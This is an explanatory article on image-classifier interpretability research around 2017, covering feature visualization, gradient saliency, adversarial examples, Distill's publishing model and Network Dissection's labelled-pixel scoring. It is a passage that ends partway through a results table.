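# Interpretability research in 2017: feature visualization, saliency maps and the dispute over rigor

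## Image classifiers and the tools for looking inside them before 2017

In February 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim defined interpretability as the ability to explain a model, or to present it in understandable terms, to a human. A model here is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Much of the interpretability work of 2017 concerned neural networks that sort photographs into categories, and much of its output was pictures. Some were synthetic images meant to show what a part of the network responds to. Others were heat maps over a photograph, meant to show which pixels led to the network's answer.

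It is unclear what would count as evidence that such a picture correctly shows what a network has learned. People judging by eye will favour images they can recognise, but a network may compute things that don't resemble anything familiar to a person. This problem has existed since the methods were first developed. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) compared three ways of drawing what part of a network responds to. They wrote that they had no objective measure for choosing among the three, and leaned towards one because its results looked more interesting. Six years later, in *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) suggested visualizing a network's features to check that it had learned the right ones.

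### From pixels to class scores

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers. GoogLeNet, the network behind many of the best-known pictures in this research, takes a 224-by-224-pixel image with red, green and blue values for each pixel, 150,528 numbers in all. It returns 1,000 numbers, one for each category it can identify. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) described its design.

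The network processes an image in layers. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes the standard design. Each layer slides a set of filters across its input. A filter is a small grid of weights, 7 by 7 in GoogLeNet's first layer. At every position, the network multiplies the weights by the input values beneath them, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. Some layers then keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the grid. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so a filter deep in the network combines values that earlier layers have already combined.

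A filter's output at one position is called an activation. Applying the same filter at every position produces a grid of activations called a channel. A neuron is one position in one channel, and "unit" can mean either a neuron or a channel. One of GoogLeNet's middle layers has 512 channels on a 14-by-14 grid, so it contains 100,352 neurons. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* counts over 5,000 channels in the whole network.

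Training sets the weights automatically by running labelled photographs through the network and repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce its errors. The layer sizes that Szegedy and colleagues published add up to roughly 6.8 million weights. Each filter ends up as whatever helped to reduce the errors, and no document lists what each one does.

The labelled photographs came from ImageNet, which by August 2014 held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). The annual ImageNet challenge used 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. It ranked entries by top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label is missing from the program's five best guesses. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error as 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012, 6.7% in 2014, when GoogLeNet won,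 and 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained person. The organisers then retired the classification contest. GoogLeNet reached 6.7% by averaging seven networks over 144 crops of each image. A single network given one crop, which is closer to what people visualize, had an error of 10.07%.

GoogLeNet's last layer gives each category a score, or logit, which can be any number. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. For category $c$ with score $S_c$,

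$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_k \exp(S_k)}$$

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, produced their images by maximizing a category's score before softmax, rather than its probability after softmax, because an image can reach a high probability for "goose" merely by containing nothing that resembles the alternatives. For example, if three categories score 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives the first a probability of 67%. Lowering each of the other two scores by one point raises that probability to 84%, although the first category's score has not changed. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also got better-looking images from the scores, but they were less sure of the reason, which might just be that it is harder to optimize through softmax.

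Google's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a blog post announcing the article of the same name, describes a progression across GoogLeNet's layers from edges to textures, then to patterns, then to parts of objects. Zeiler and Fergus had reported a similar progression in a different network, with corners in layer 2, mesh and lettering in layer 3, dog faces and birds' legs in layer 4, and entire keyboards and dogs in layer 5. The agreement between two visualization methods is some evidence for the progression, but both accounts rest on the images those methods produced, and nobody had an independent record of what the layers detected to check them against.

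### Gradients and adversarial examples

Most of these methods depend on the gradient of an output with respect to the input. The gradient is a list with one entry for each input number, and each entry is the rate at which the output changes when that number alone changes slightly.

For a classifier whose input has only two pixels, $a$ and $b$, and whose score is $S = 3a - 0.5b$, the gradient is $(3, -0.5)$. Raising $a$ by 0.1 adds 0.3 to the score, and raising $b$ by 0.1 subtracts 0.05. A researcher can use the gradient in two ways. To build an input with a high score, they start from any input and repeatedly step along the gradient, which brightens $a$ and more slowly darkens $b$. To explain the score of an existing input, they treat the size of each gradient entry as the importance of that pixel, which makes $a$ six times as important as $b$.

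Even in this toy example, where nothing is hidden, "importance" is ambiguous. If $a$ is 0.1 and $b$ is 1, then $a$ contributes 0.3 to the score and $b$ contributes −0.5, so $b$ has the larger effect on the total, but the gradient ranks $a$ far ahead. The gradient measures how the score would change if a pixel changed a little, while the contributions measure how much each pixel added to or subtracted from the total. Both are reasonable things to want to know.

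A real network is not linear, so its gradient differs from one image to the next. Simonyan and colleagues therefore treated the score as approximately linear near a given photograph, where $S(I) \approx w^{T}I + b$ and $w$ is the gradient at that photograph. Further away the approximation can fail. Computing the gradient takes only one backward pass through the network, using the same procedure as training. Training uses that procedure to adjust the weights, but a researcher can instead keep the weights fixed and adjust the image to draw what a class looks like.

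In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a wrong label of their choosing. They succeeded on every image they tried, with changes that people can hardly see. In one published set, the 2012 contest winner, AlexNet, labelled every altered photograph an ostrich. They called such inputs adversarial examples and found that many also fooled networks trained separately on other data. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed the effect to many small changes adding up. If a linear score has $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$, then shifting every input by $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, raises the score by $\epsilon m n$. They fooled GoogLeNet with an $\epsilon$ of 0.007, about the smallest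 step that an 8-bit image can record. If the average weight were 0.01, for example, each shift would add an average of 0.00007 to a linear score, and 150,528 shifts would add about 10.5.

Synthesizing an image to excite a unit is nearly the same process as making an adversarial example. The usual difference, as *Learned Features* points out, is that an adversarial example starts from a photograph and a feature visualization starts from random noise. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced images that mean nothing to people but that networks labelled as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence. A strong response to a synthetic image is therefore poor evidence, by itself, that the image shows what the network responds to in ordinary photographs.

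### Two families of methods

In their November 2017 article in the online journal Distill, Olah and colleagues sorted the field into two threads. Feature visualization generates examples to show what a network, or some part of it, responds to. Attribution finds which part of a given example is responsible for the network's response. The names had not settled, and they noted that some papers had used "feature visualization" for what they called attribution. Techniques that score each part of an input by its importance to the output are also commonly called saliency methods, and the resulting heat maps are called saliency maps.

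If GoogLeNet labels a photograph "Siberian husky", feature visualization can synthesize an image, without using the photograph, that drives the husky score as high as possible. A saliency method marks the pixels in the photograph that mattered for the label, which may lie on the dog or on the snow behind it. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, a June 2017 tutorial by Montavon, Samek and Müller, made nearly the same distinction, between interpreting a concept that a model has learned and explaining one of its decisions.

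The two kinds of picture need different evidence. A synthetic image is meant to show what a unit responds to in general, so the natural check is to see what else excites that unit, especially real photographs. A saliency map is meant to show how much each pixel mattered to one decision, which is harder to check because nobody can look up a pixel's true importance. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that an image has thousands of unknown importance scores and the network supplies only one prediction to constrain them, so infinitely many maps fit. Researchers have to add requirements to narrow the choice, and people can disagree about those requirements. Researchers use the word "faithfulness" for how closely an explanation reflects what the model computes, as opposed to how plausible it looks to people.

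### Methods from 2009 to 2016

Erhan and colleagues introduced activation maximization, which feature visualization later built on. They started with random pixels and used gradient ascent to increase one unit's activation. On handwritten digits and on photographic patches of 12 by 12 pixels, nine random starts mostly led to the same pattern, but on patches of 20 by 20 pixels they no longer did. As a modest test, the researchers fed each pattern back into the network and found that it excited mainly the unit it came from.

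Zeiler and Fergus used a procedure they called deconvolution, which ran the network's operations in reverse to trace one activation back to the pixels that had caused it. To check the results, they slid a grey square over each photograph and found that a channel's activity fell sharply when the square covered the region shown in that channel's picture. In one of their three examples, the strongest channel responded to lettering on a car, but the classifier's output depended most on the wheel, so the strongest response did not necessarily show what mattered most to the classification.

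A month later, Simonyan and colleagues published gradient saliency maps and showed that deconvolution and the gradient differ only in how they treat the step that sets negative values to zero. They entered their maps in the 2013 object localization contest and, without training on any location labels, got a top-5 error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. That is impressive, but the contest measures whether a map lands on the object. If a network recognized huskies by the snow, an accurate map would highlight the snow and score badly.

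That same winter, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues raised a doubt, in their paper on adversarial examples, about visualizing single units at all. They collected the images that most activated one unit, and then the images that most activated a random direction, meaning a random weighted combination of the units in a layer. The two collections looked equally coherent.

In 2015 the synthetic images became recognizable, largely because researchers began constraining them to resemble natural photographs. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several such constraints. Mordvintsev and colleagues found that one network's images of dumbbells included a muscular arm, perhaps because the training photographs had never shown a dumbbell without one. They also amplified whatever a layer detected in an existing picture, which turned clouds into birds. Two weeks later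 they released the code in a post titled *DeepDream* (2015).

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which works on any classifier and needs no gradient. LIME divides an image into patches, greys out random selections of them and records the classifier's output each time. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions close to the original. The patches with the largest positive coefficients are the explanation. In a well-known demonstration, the researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf and no husky stood in snow. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted this deliberately bad classifier before they saw LIME's explanations and 3 did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

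That experiment shows that explanations can correct people's judgments when they can recognize the flaw. Ribeiro and colleagues tested separately whether LIME's explanations were faithful to the model. They trained simple classifiers of product reviews that used at most ten words for any review, so they knew which words mattered, and LIME recovered over 90% of them. Few earlier methods had been tested against known answers. However, the test covered word-counting models, and there is no comparable list of the features a deep image network uses.

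### February 2017 to October 2018

The main publications and events of the period came in this order:

- February 2017: Doshi-Velez and Kim, *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*
- March 2017: Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*
- April 2017: Bau, Zhou and colleagues, *Network Dissection*
- May 2017: Lundberg and Lee, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*
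- June 2017: Smilkov and colleagues, *SmoothGrad*
- October 2017: Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*
- November 2017: Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*; Olah and colleagues, *Feature Visualization*; Kim and colleagues, *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*
- December 2017: debates on rigor and interpretability at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in Long Beach, California
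- March 2018: Olah and Satyanarayan (2018), *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*; Morcos and colleagues, *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*
- October 2018: Adebayo and colleagues, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*

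## Feature visualization: the method in the 2017 Distill article

By 2017, researchers had been synthesizing images to activate parts of neural networks for eight years, and most of the notable papers had offered a new way to keep the images from turning into noise. In *Feature Visualization*, published on 7 November 2017, Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert compared these methods, added one of their own and generated an image for every channel of GoogLeNet. Nearly all of their evidence is images, which they judged mostly by eye, so what a reader can conclude depends heavily on how they made the images.

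### Choosing what to maximize

The procedure is the gradient ascent that Erhan and colleagues introduced in 2009. The researcher starts from random noise and picks some quantity inside the network to increase, called the objective. If $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $f$ is the objective and $\eta$ sets the size of the step, then

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta \nabla f(x_t)$$

The first example in *Feature Visualization* is unit 11 of mixed4a, one of GoogLeNet's middle layers, at steps 0, 4, 48 and 2,048. The authors listed five objectives:

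| Objective | Quantity to increase | What the image is meant to show |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One activation at one position | What a detector responds to at that spot |
| Channel | The activations of one channel at all positions | What the same detector responds to anywhere |
| Layer (DeepDream) | The squares of all activations in a layer | Whatever the layer already responds to |
| Class logit | The category's score before softmax | Evidence for the category |
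| Class probability | The category's share after softmax | The category as against its rivals |

Squaring the activations in the layer objective gives strong activations more weight. The gradient of $a^2$ is $2a$, so an activation of 10 has ten times as much influence on the image as an activation of 1.

Most of the images in the article use the channel objective. A channel in mixed4a has 196 neurons, one for each position, so the image usually shows one motif repeated across the frame. *Feature Visualization — Appendix* suggests that the neuron objective often helps in layer 4c, where the motifs become more complex.

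For whole categories the logit gave better images than the probability, which an image can raise just by suppressing the alternatives. The gradient of the logarithm of the probability shows how:

$$\nabla \log P_c = \nabla S_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k$$

The first term adds evidence for category $c$, and the second removes evidence for whichever categories currently have a high probability. Maximizing the logit keeps only the first term. Simonyan and colleagues also tried maximizing the probability, and wrote that the results "were not visually prominent".

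The other explanation Olah and colleagues considered is that softmax makes the optimization hard. The gradient of the probability is $P_c$ times the expression above. If 1,000 categories start out about equally likely, $P_c$ is about 0.001, so the gradient is very small. Maximizing the logarithm of the probability removes that factor. Olah and colleagues tried a version of this, and the images seemed no better than with the raw probability. That counts somewhat against this explanation, although they reported the result only as an impression.

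### Why the plain method produces noise

Without further constraints, the procedure produces an image full of fine patterns that change sharply from one pixel to the next. The unit responds strongly to these patterns, but a person can't interpret them. Tuning the step size doesn't help. After enough steps, some of what the unit detects in photographs tends to become visible, but the image is still mostly noise. Olah and colleagues thought these patterns were closely related to adversarial examples.

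"Feature Visualization" says that the source of the patterns isn't fully understood, but that an important part seems to be two operations that shrink the grid as an image moves through the network. GoogLeNet's first layer moves its 7-by-7 filter two pixels at a time, so pixels in one column fall under four horizontal filter positions and pixels in the next column fall under three. The same happens vertically, so a pixel can contribute to 16, 12 or 9 outputs depending on its position. The gradient adds up those contributions, so it carries a checkerboard pattern unrelated to the picture. Pooling has a similar effect because it keeps only the largest value in a neighbourhood and passes the gradient only to that value's position. Each such layer adds its own grid pattern to the gradient, and gradient ascent copies them all into the image.

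### The spectrum of regularization

A constraint that pushes the image towards something more natural is called a regularizer. Simonyan and colleagues had used a simple one. They maximized

$$S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$$

where the second term is the sum of the squared pixel values and $\lambda$ sets its weight. This keeps the pixels from becoming extreme, but it can't distinguish noise from a picture. A row of six pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 has the same sum of squares, 3, as the row 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1.

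Olah and colleagues arranged the known regularizers by strength. Optimization with no constraint, at the weak end, yields adversarial examples. At the strong end, the researcher searches the dataset for real photographs that strongly activate the unit instead of synthesizing an image. Three families of methods fall in between.

Frequency penalties act on the noise directly. One kind, total variation, penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels. If the differences are squared, the penalty is 5 for the alternating row above and 1 for the row with a single edge. Another kind blurs the image slightly after every step, which in effect penalizes higher frequencies more. Both kinds also penalize real edges, so they soften the outlines that make a picture recognizable. Some researchers replaced the blur with a bilateral filter, which smooths an area without smoothing across its edges.

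Transformation robustness requires the image to keep exciting the unit after small random changes. Before each optimization step, the researcher shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly, which in effect maximizes the average of $f(T(x))$ over many random transformations $T$. Moving a checkerboard by one pixel can break its exact alignment with the network's filters, but a dog's ear remains recognizable after the same shift. The demonstration in *Feature Visualization* uses a shift of one pixel, a rotation of 5 degrees and a scaling of 1.1. The article reports that even small transformations were very effective, especially when combined with a frequency penalty.

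Learned priors use a second model that has been trained on photographs. One version is a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic image. The researcher optimizes the list instead of the pixels, so every candidate looks like a photograph. Another version estimates how probable an image is and adds that to the objective. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log p(x \mid c) = \log P_c(x) + \log p(x) - \log p(c)$$

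so someone who maximizes the category's probability together with the image's own probability is looking for a typical picture of that category. This also makes the class probability a sensible objective again, since the prior no longer allows an image that merely lacks everything else.

Learned priors give the most photorealistic results, but it may be unclear which details came from the network under study and which from the prior. Suppose a unit responds only to snouts. A generator trained on photographs, where snouts are attached to faces, would probably draw the face too, and a reader would mistake the unit for a face detector. Weak regularization brings in fewer assumptions about photographs, but its images have less connection to the inputs the network receives in use. No point on the spectrum from weak regularization to learned priors avoids both problems, and the authors didn't propose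 a way to measure either.

### Preconditioning

The authors described preconditioning as probably their biggest technical contribution. In earlier work, Mordvintsev found that evening out the frequencies in the gradient greatly changed the images. Olah then reinterpreted this as gradient ascent in a different coordinate system, with step sizes that adapt as it runs. The two tried several ways of describing an image.

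Gradient ascent takes the steepest direction, which depends on how one measures the distance between two images. If the only rule is that no pixel may change by more than a fixed amount, the steepest step changes every pixel by that full amount. Goodfellow and colleagues made their adversarial examples this way. Olah and colleagues found that measuring distance this way increases the high frequencies, and they wanted a measure that would reduce them.

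The authors chose how to represent images by looking at what photographs have in common. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so pixels are a redundant way to describe it. The Fourier transform describes it as a sum of waves of different frequencies. The sizes of these waves are uncorrelated when the correlation between neighbouring pixels is the same everywhere in the image. Low-frequency waves are normally much larger than high-frequency waves, so the authors scaled them all to have equal energy. The red, green and blue values are also correlated, so the authors measured that correlation in the training set and removed it with a linear transformation.

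The effect on the noise follows from the chain rule. In photographs, the size of a wave falls roughly in inverse proportion to its frequency, so the image can be written as

$$x = \sum_k \frac{z_k}{f_k} b_k$$

where $b_k$ is a wave, $f_k$ is its frequency and $z_k$ is the number that the optimizer adjusts. If the gradient along $b_k$ is $g_k$, then the gradient with respect to $z_k$ is $g_k / f_k$. A step in $z_k$ changes the image by another factor of $1/f_k$, so the wave grows by $\eta g_k / f_k^2$. For the same gradient, a ripple that repeats 50 times across the image grows 2,500 times more slowly than one that repeats once. The optimizer the authors used, Adam, adapts the step size for each variable, which would bring the ratio closer to 50. Fine detail can still form if the gradient keeps asking for it.

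A preconditioner changes the route the optimization takes but, unlike a regularizer, leaves the images' scores unchanged. If it only sped things up, it would produce clean images without adding any assumption about what the network has learned. But the objective has many local peaks, and a different route can end at a different peak. Olah and colleagues had evidence for both possibilities. Ordinary gradient ascent kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that it was heading somewhere similar, only very slowly. However, when they switched off every other constraint, the preconditioner alone seemed to reduce the high-frequency patterns. They said it was hard to tell, and that a really fair comparison was difficult because each method has its own settings. In the abstract of *Feature Visualization* they were more confident, describing the images as often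 limited by optimization problems that standard techniques can solve. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) later took up the general idea of optimizing an image through a description other than its pixels.

### The recipe

Unless they noted otherwise, the authors ran Adam for 2,560 steps at a learning rate of 0.05, in the colour-decorrelated Fourier coordinates. At every step they applied these transformations in order:

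1. Pad the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artifacts at the edges.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by a factor chosen at random from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop off the padding.

The scales and angles give 55 combinations, not counting the shifts. A pattern keeps growing only if it activates the unit under most of them.

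### Several images for one unit

Even a good optimized image shows only one thing that activates the unit. A dog detector should respond to both a close-up of a face and a side view of a whole dog, but gradient ascent will produce only one of these views. Earlier researchers had grouped the training photographs by the activations they produced and generated one image for each group, or had started the optimization from several different photographs. Olah and colleagues instead optimized several images at once and added a term to the objective that rewards differences among them.

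The term compares the images by texture, using a device from research on transferring artistic styles. For each image they computed a Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of channels in a layer is active at the same positions:

$$G_{i,j} = \sum_{x,y} \text{layer}_n[x,y,i] \cdot \text{layer}_n[x,y,j]$$

If $g_a$ is the Gram matrix of image $a$ written out as one long vector, the diversity term $D$ is the sum of the cosine similarities between every pair of images, with a minus sign:

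$$D = -\sum_{a \neq b} \frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{\lVert g_a \rVert \, \lVert g_b \rVert}$$

In a layer with two channels and four positions, image A might activate both channels at the first two positions, and image B might activate both at the last two. Every entry of both Gram matrices is then 2, so their similarity is 1 even though the pattern has moved. Image C activates the first channel at the first two positions and the second channel at the last two. Its Gram matrix has 2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, and its similarity to A's is about 0.71. The term therefore rewards changing which patterns appear together, but not moving a dog's face from left to right.

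Unit 143 of mixed4a shows how diverse images can change the interpretation of a unit. The single optimized image contained eyes and edges that curved only downwards, so a reader might well conclude that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. Some of the diverse images had no eyes, and one had edges curving upwards. The authors revised their guess to fur texture and then looked at photographs that activated the unit. These were broadly consistent with the new guess and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

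This is probably the best piece of reasoning in the article, because the authors made a guess that the photographs could have contradicted. The spoon is especially useful, since nobody would expect it from a detector of dogs' heads. But this is only one unit, which they chose as an illustration, and they made the comparison by eye. Without the photographs, the only way to choose between the two readings would have been to trust the later images more.

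The authors noted that the pressure to make images different can introduce unrelated things, such as eyes. The diverse images are therefore more useful for showing what a unit doesn't need than what it does. If an image without eyes strongly excites unit 143, the unit doesn't need eyes, but eyes in another image that excites it may be there only to make that image differ from the rest. The authors also found the variety sometimes unnatural. For unit 9 of mixed5a, which responds to balls, they would have liked to see soccer balls clearly separated from golf and tennis balls, but the method didn't produce that.

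### Causes and correlates

Although photographs that excite a unit are easy to find and come from the same source as the network's training data, Olah and colleagues argued for synthesizing images because photographs also show things that merely accompany what the unit detects. They gave four examples from the layer mixed4a. Unit 6 responds to photographs of baseballs, but the optimized image suggests stripes. Unit 240 could be detecting animal faces or only snouts, unit 453 clouds or fluffiness, and unit 492 buildings or the sky behind them. Photographs show both candidates together, whereas optimization need not produce a ball if stripes are enough to excite the unit.

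The argument is sound but incomplete. Whatever the optimizer adds because it raises the activation is, by construction, a cause of that activation. But the high-frequency noise is also a cause, and a very strong one. The authors removed it because such patterns don't occur in real life, so they wanted only the causes that operate on photographs. Optimization can't pick those out without a regularizer, which brings back some information about what photographs look like, along with the risk of misleading correlations that optimization was supposed to remove.

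The network itself has also learned some correlations. The dumbbells that Mordvintsev and colleagues synthesized in 2015 came with an arm attached. The arm presumably raised the score, so the image correctly reflected the network, but it didn't separate a dumbbell from the things that usually appear beside one. Optimization can isolate what causes the network's response, whether or not a person would regard it as part of the object.

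The article makes its case with pairs of pictures. Removing the stitching from a photograph of a baseball and checking whether the activation falls would settle the question about unit 6 more directly. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict the effect of covering part of a photograph, and found that optimized images helped them no more than ordinary photographs did. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) found that networks process optimized images along largely different paths from natural ones, which weakens any claim that optimized images explain how a network responds to natural ones.

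### Units that mix several things

*Feature Visualization* concludes that single neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network. Unit 55 of mixed4e in GoogLeNet, for example, responds to cats, foxes and cars. Both the diverse images and the photographs show all three, so this doesn't look like an artifact of the method. Researchers later called such neurons polysemantic. The article and its appendix are more cautious than the blog post announcing the article, in which Google's researchers wrote that they could visualize what every neuron in GoogLeNet detects.

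Unit 55 is not the only unit of its kind. *Feature Visualization — Appendix* notes that units reacting to several unrelated concepts begin to appear in layer 4d. In 4e, many units either distinguish particular animal species or react to several concepts, which usually still look alike. One reacts to both satellite dishes and sombreros, and another to turtle shells and fretted instruments. In 5b, the last of these layers, the images become mostly "nonsensical collages" and the units no longer seem to correspond to meaningful ideas. The progression from edges to parts of objects therefore breaks down just before the network's output.

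Directions that combine several units might be better to study than single units. Olah and colleagues added a unit for black-and-white images to a unit for mosaics and got a black-and-white mosaic. They also drew images partway between two units, using an extra objective to align neighbouring images and make them look better. In their experience, random directions often seemed interpretable too, though less often than single units. These demonstrations involve only two directions at a time, whereas a real image involves hundreds. They wrote that they had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions", or whether especially meaningful ones exist. In March 2018, Olah and Satyanarayan added that the 2017 work had not shown how the units connect to what the network does in practice.

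### Distill as a place to publish

Google researchers Shan Carter and Chris Olah founded *Distill* eight months before *Feature Visualization* appeared there. They announced the journal on 20 March 2017, in collaboration with OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research (Carter and Olah, 2017). They argued that conferences and journals couldn't publish interactive diagrams, so people who made them got no academic credit. *Distill* also offered prizes of $10,000 for outstanding explanations. In a launch post, Nielsen (2017), a member of the journal's steering committee, set the more ambitious goal of turning readers into users who could change a model, try out a hypothesis and see the result at once.

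Olah and Carter (2017), in *Research Debt*, explained the thinking behind Distill two days after its launch. They argued that a field accumulates debt when researchers publish ideas without working out how to explain them. If explaining an idea well takes effort $a$ and each of $N$ readers needs effort $b$ to understand it, the total is $a + bN$, so with many readers it is worth putting more effort into the explanation. Olah's average blog post had over 100,000 readers, and saving each of them one second would save about 30 hours. They also thought a good explanation often changes the idea itself. Their argument is a good reason to value an article like *Feature Visualization*, which mostly organizes other people's methods, but not to think the pictures are right, since a clear explanation of a mistaken reading would save readers just as much time.

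The journal conducted peer review through the issue tracker on GitHub, a code-sharing site. According to Distill's submission policy, each article's repository and reviews become public when the article is published. Readers can still raise objections there after publication, and the editors may show a serious one in the article's margin if the authors don't address it. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed 11 open issues for *Feature Visualization*.

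Because Olah was both an editor of the journal and an author of the article, Ian Goodfellow ran the review. Goodfellow was a member of the steering committee and a co-author of the early papers on adversarial examples. The article lists three anonymous reviews, and the authors wrote that they couldn't have published it without him. Distill (2018) reported that the journal had published 12 papers, that its community was small and full of social ties, and that it often needed independent editors. Its policy now called for an acting editor at arm's length from the authors whenever an editor had a conflict of interest.

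When Distill (2021) announced a hiatus on 2 July 2021, its editors wrote that some people saw the editors' own articles in the journal as a sign of "a kind of corruption", and that they had held back several for that reason. They also described burnout. Volunteers had spent 50 hours or more improving some of the early submissions, and then had to accept or reject work by authors they had been mentoring. The editors no longer believed that having a journal changed how seriously institutions took interactive work. They also doubted that ordinary peer review was very effective at catching errors, and thought reviewers should concentrate on controversial and important papers. The journal hasn't reopened.

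### What a reader can check

The interactive figures show what the regularizers do. In one, the reader can adjust the total-variation penalty or the blur and compare the image at steps 1, 32, 128, 256 and 2,048. Most papers show only the setting their authors liked best. But the authors still chose the range of settings here, and the figures don't show which version is closest to what the unit responds to.

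The appendix addresses a more common worry, that researchers publish only the few units that look good. Readers can scroll through all the channels in a layer and count how many make sense to them. The evidence for mixed units and for the collages in layer 5b is available only because the authors published everything. However, they labelled their pictures of random directions "hand-picked for interpretability", so readers can't use those to estimate how often a random direction looks meaningful. OpenAI's *Microscope* later extended the same approach to eight vision models, with images for every significant layer.

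Readers can make a stronger check by running the code, which the authors released as Lucid, an open-source library. Its repository dates from 25 January 2018, eleven weeks after the article, according to Ecosyste.ms. Lucid's tutorial notebook runs in a web browser, so readers don't need to install anything on their own machine. They can change the objective, remove the rotations or switch off the preconditioner to see how much a particular image depends on each choice. Few readers do this. By August 2018, about 6,000 people had opened the notebooks attached to various articles in the journal, which Distill put at around 3% of those who had viewed the articles. Running the code has also become harder, because the volunteers who maintain Lucid never adapted it to version 2 of TensorFlow, the software it runs on, and the repository is now archived.

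Rerunning the code can't recover the versions that the authors tried and rejected. An essay published by Explainable Intelligent Systems, also titled *Feature Visualization*, mainly criticizes this kind of selection, in which researchers adjust their methods, look at the images, and keep the changes that make them more intelligible. The essay's author compares this to the difference between exploratory and confirmatory analysis in psychology, where researchers who want to test a hypothesis have to fix the analysis in advance. If people tune a method until its images make sense to them, those images are poor evidence that the network's features make sense. The author also questions whether the high-frequency patterns are noise, since nobody has shown conclusively that networks don't use them in ordinary photographs.

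Despite the criticism, the images are useful for exploration, which is a reasonable way to begin when nobody has a clear hypothesis. The idea that unit 143 responds to fur came from this kind of exploration. But rerunning the method on that unit would mostly show that the method produces similar images again. Testing the idea would require a large set of photographs in which someone had already marked where the fur is.

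## Testing what a unit responds to: labelled images, human judges and altered networks

Seven months before the Distill article appeared, researchers at MIT had assembled a large set of photographs with labelled pixels. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used it to label and score units without anyone interpreting a picture. Over the next few years, other researchers tested claims about units by deleting the units, asking people to predict how they would behave, and building networks whose visualizations were deliberately wrong.

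### Photographs with labelled pixels

The MIT collection, Broden, merges five existing data sets. Its labels cover 468 kinds of scene, 584 objects, 234 object parts, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. Scene and texture labels apply to a whole image, and most of the others mark individual pixels. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's front leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

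To label a unit, Bau and colleagues did the following:

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the level that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the data set.
3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of the image and keep the region that reaches that level.
4. Measure how well the region overlaps with the labelled pixels of each concept.
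5. Give the unit the label of the best-matching concept, and call it a detector if the overlap score is above 0.04.

If $M_k(x)$ is the region that unit $k$ picks out in image $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the area labelled with concept $c$, the overlap score is

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The sums run over all the images that have labels of the relevant type, so a few striking photographs can't produce a high score.

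Suppose a unit picks out 10,000 pixels, dogs cover 30,000, and the two areas share 5,000. Together they cover 35,000 pixels, so the score is 5,000 divided by 35,000, or 0.14. The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. If the same two areas shared only 1,539 pixels, the unit would still count as a dog detector, although about 85% of the pixels it picked out would show something else. Changing the cut-off changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the label on any particular unit.

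The score also penalizes concepts that cover a lot of the image. A unit picks out roughly 0.5% of the total area, so if a concept covers 10%, even a unit whose selected area lies entirely within the concept will score only about 0.05. This lowers the scores for colours, because every pixel is assigned one of eleven colour names.

Bau and colleagues checked the labels by showing crowd workers 15 images, with the regions where the unit responded most strongly highlighted, and asking whether a phrase described most of them. The test used AlexNet trained to recognize scenes and included only units for which raters had agreed with an earlier human-written description.

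| Layer | Units included | Human descriptions accepted | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
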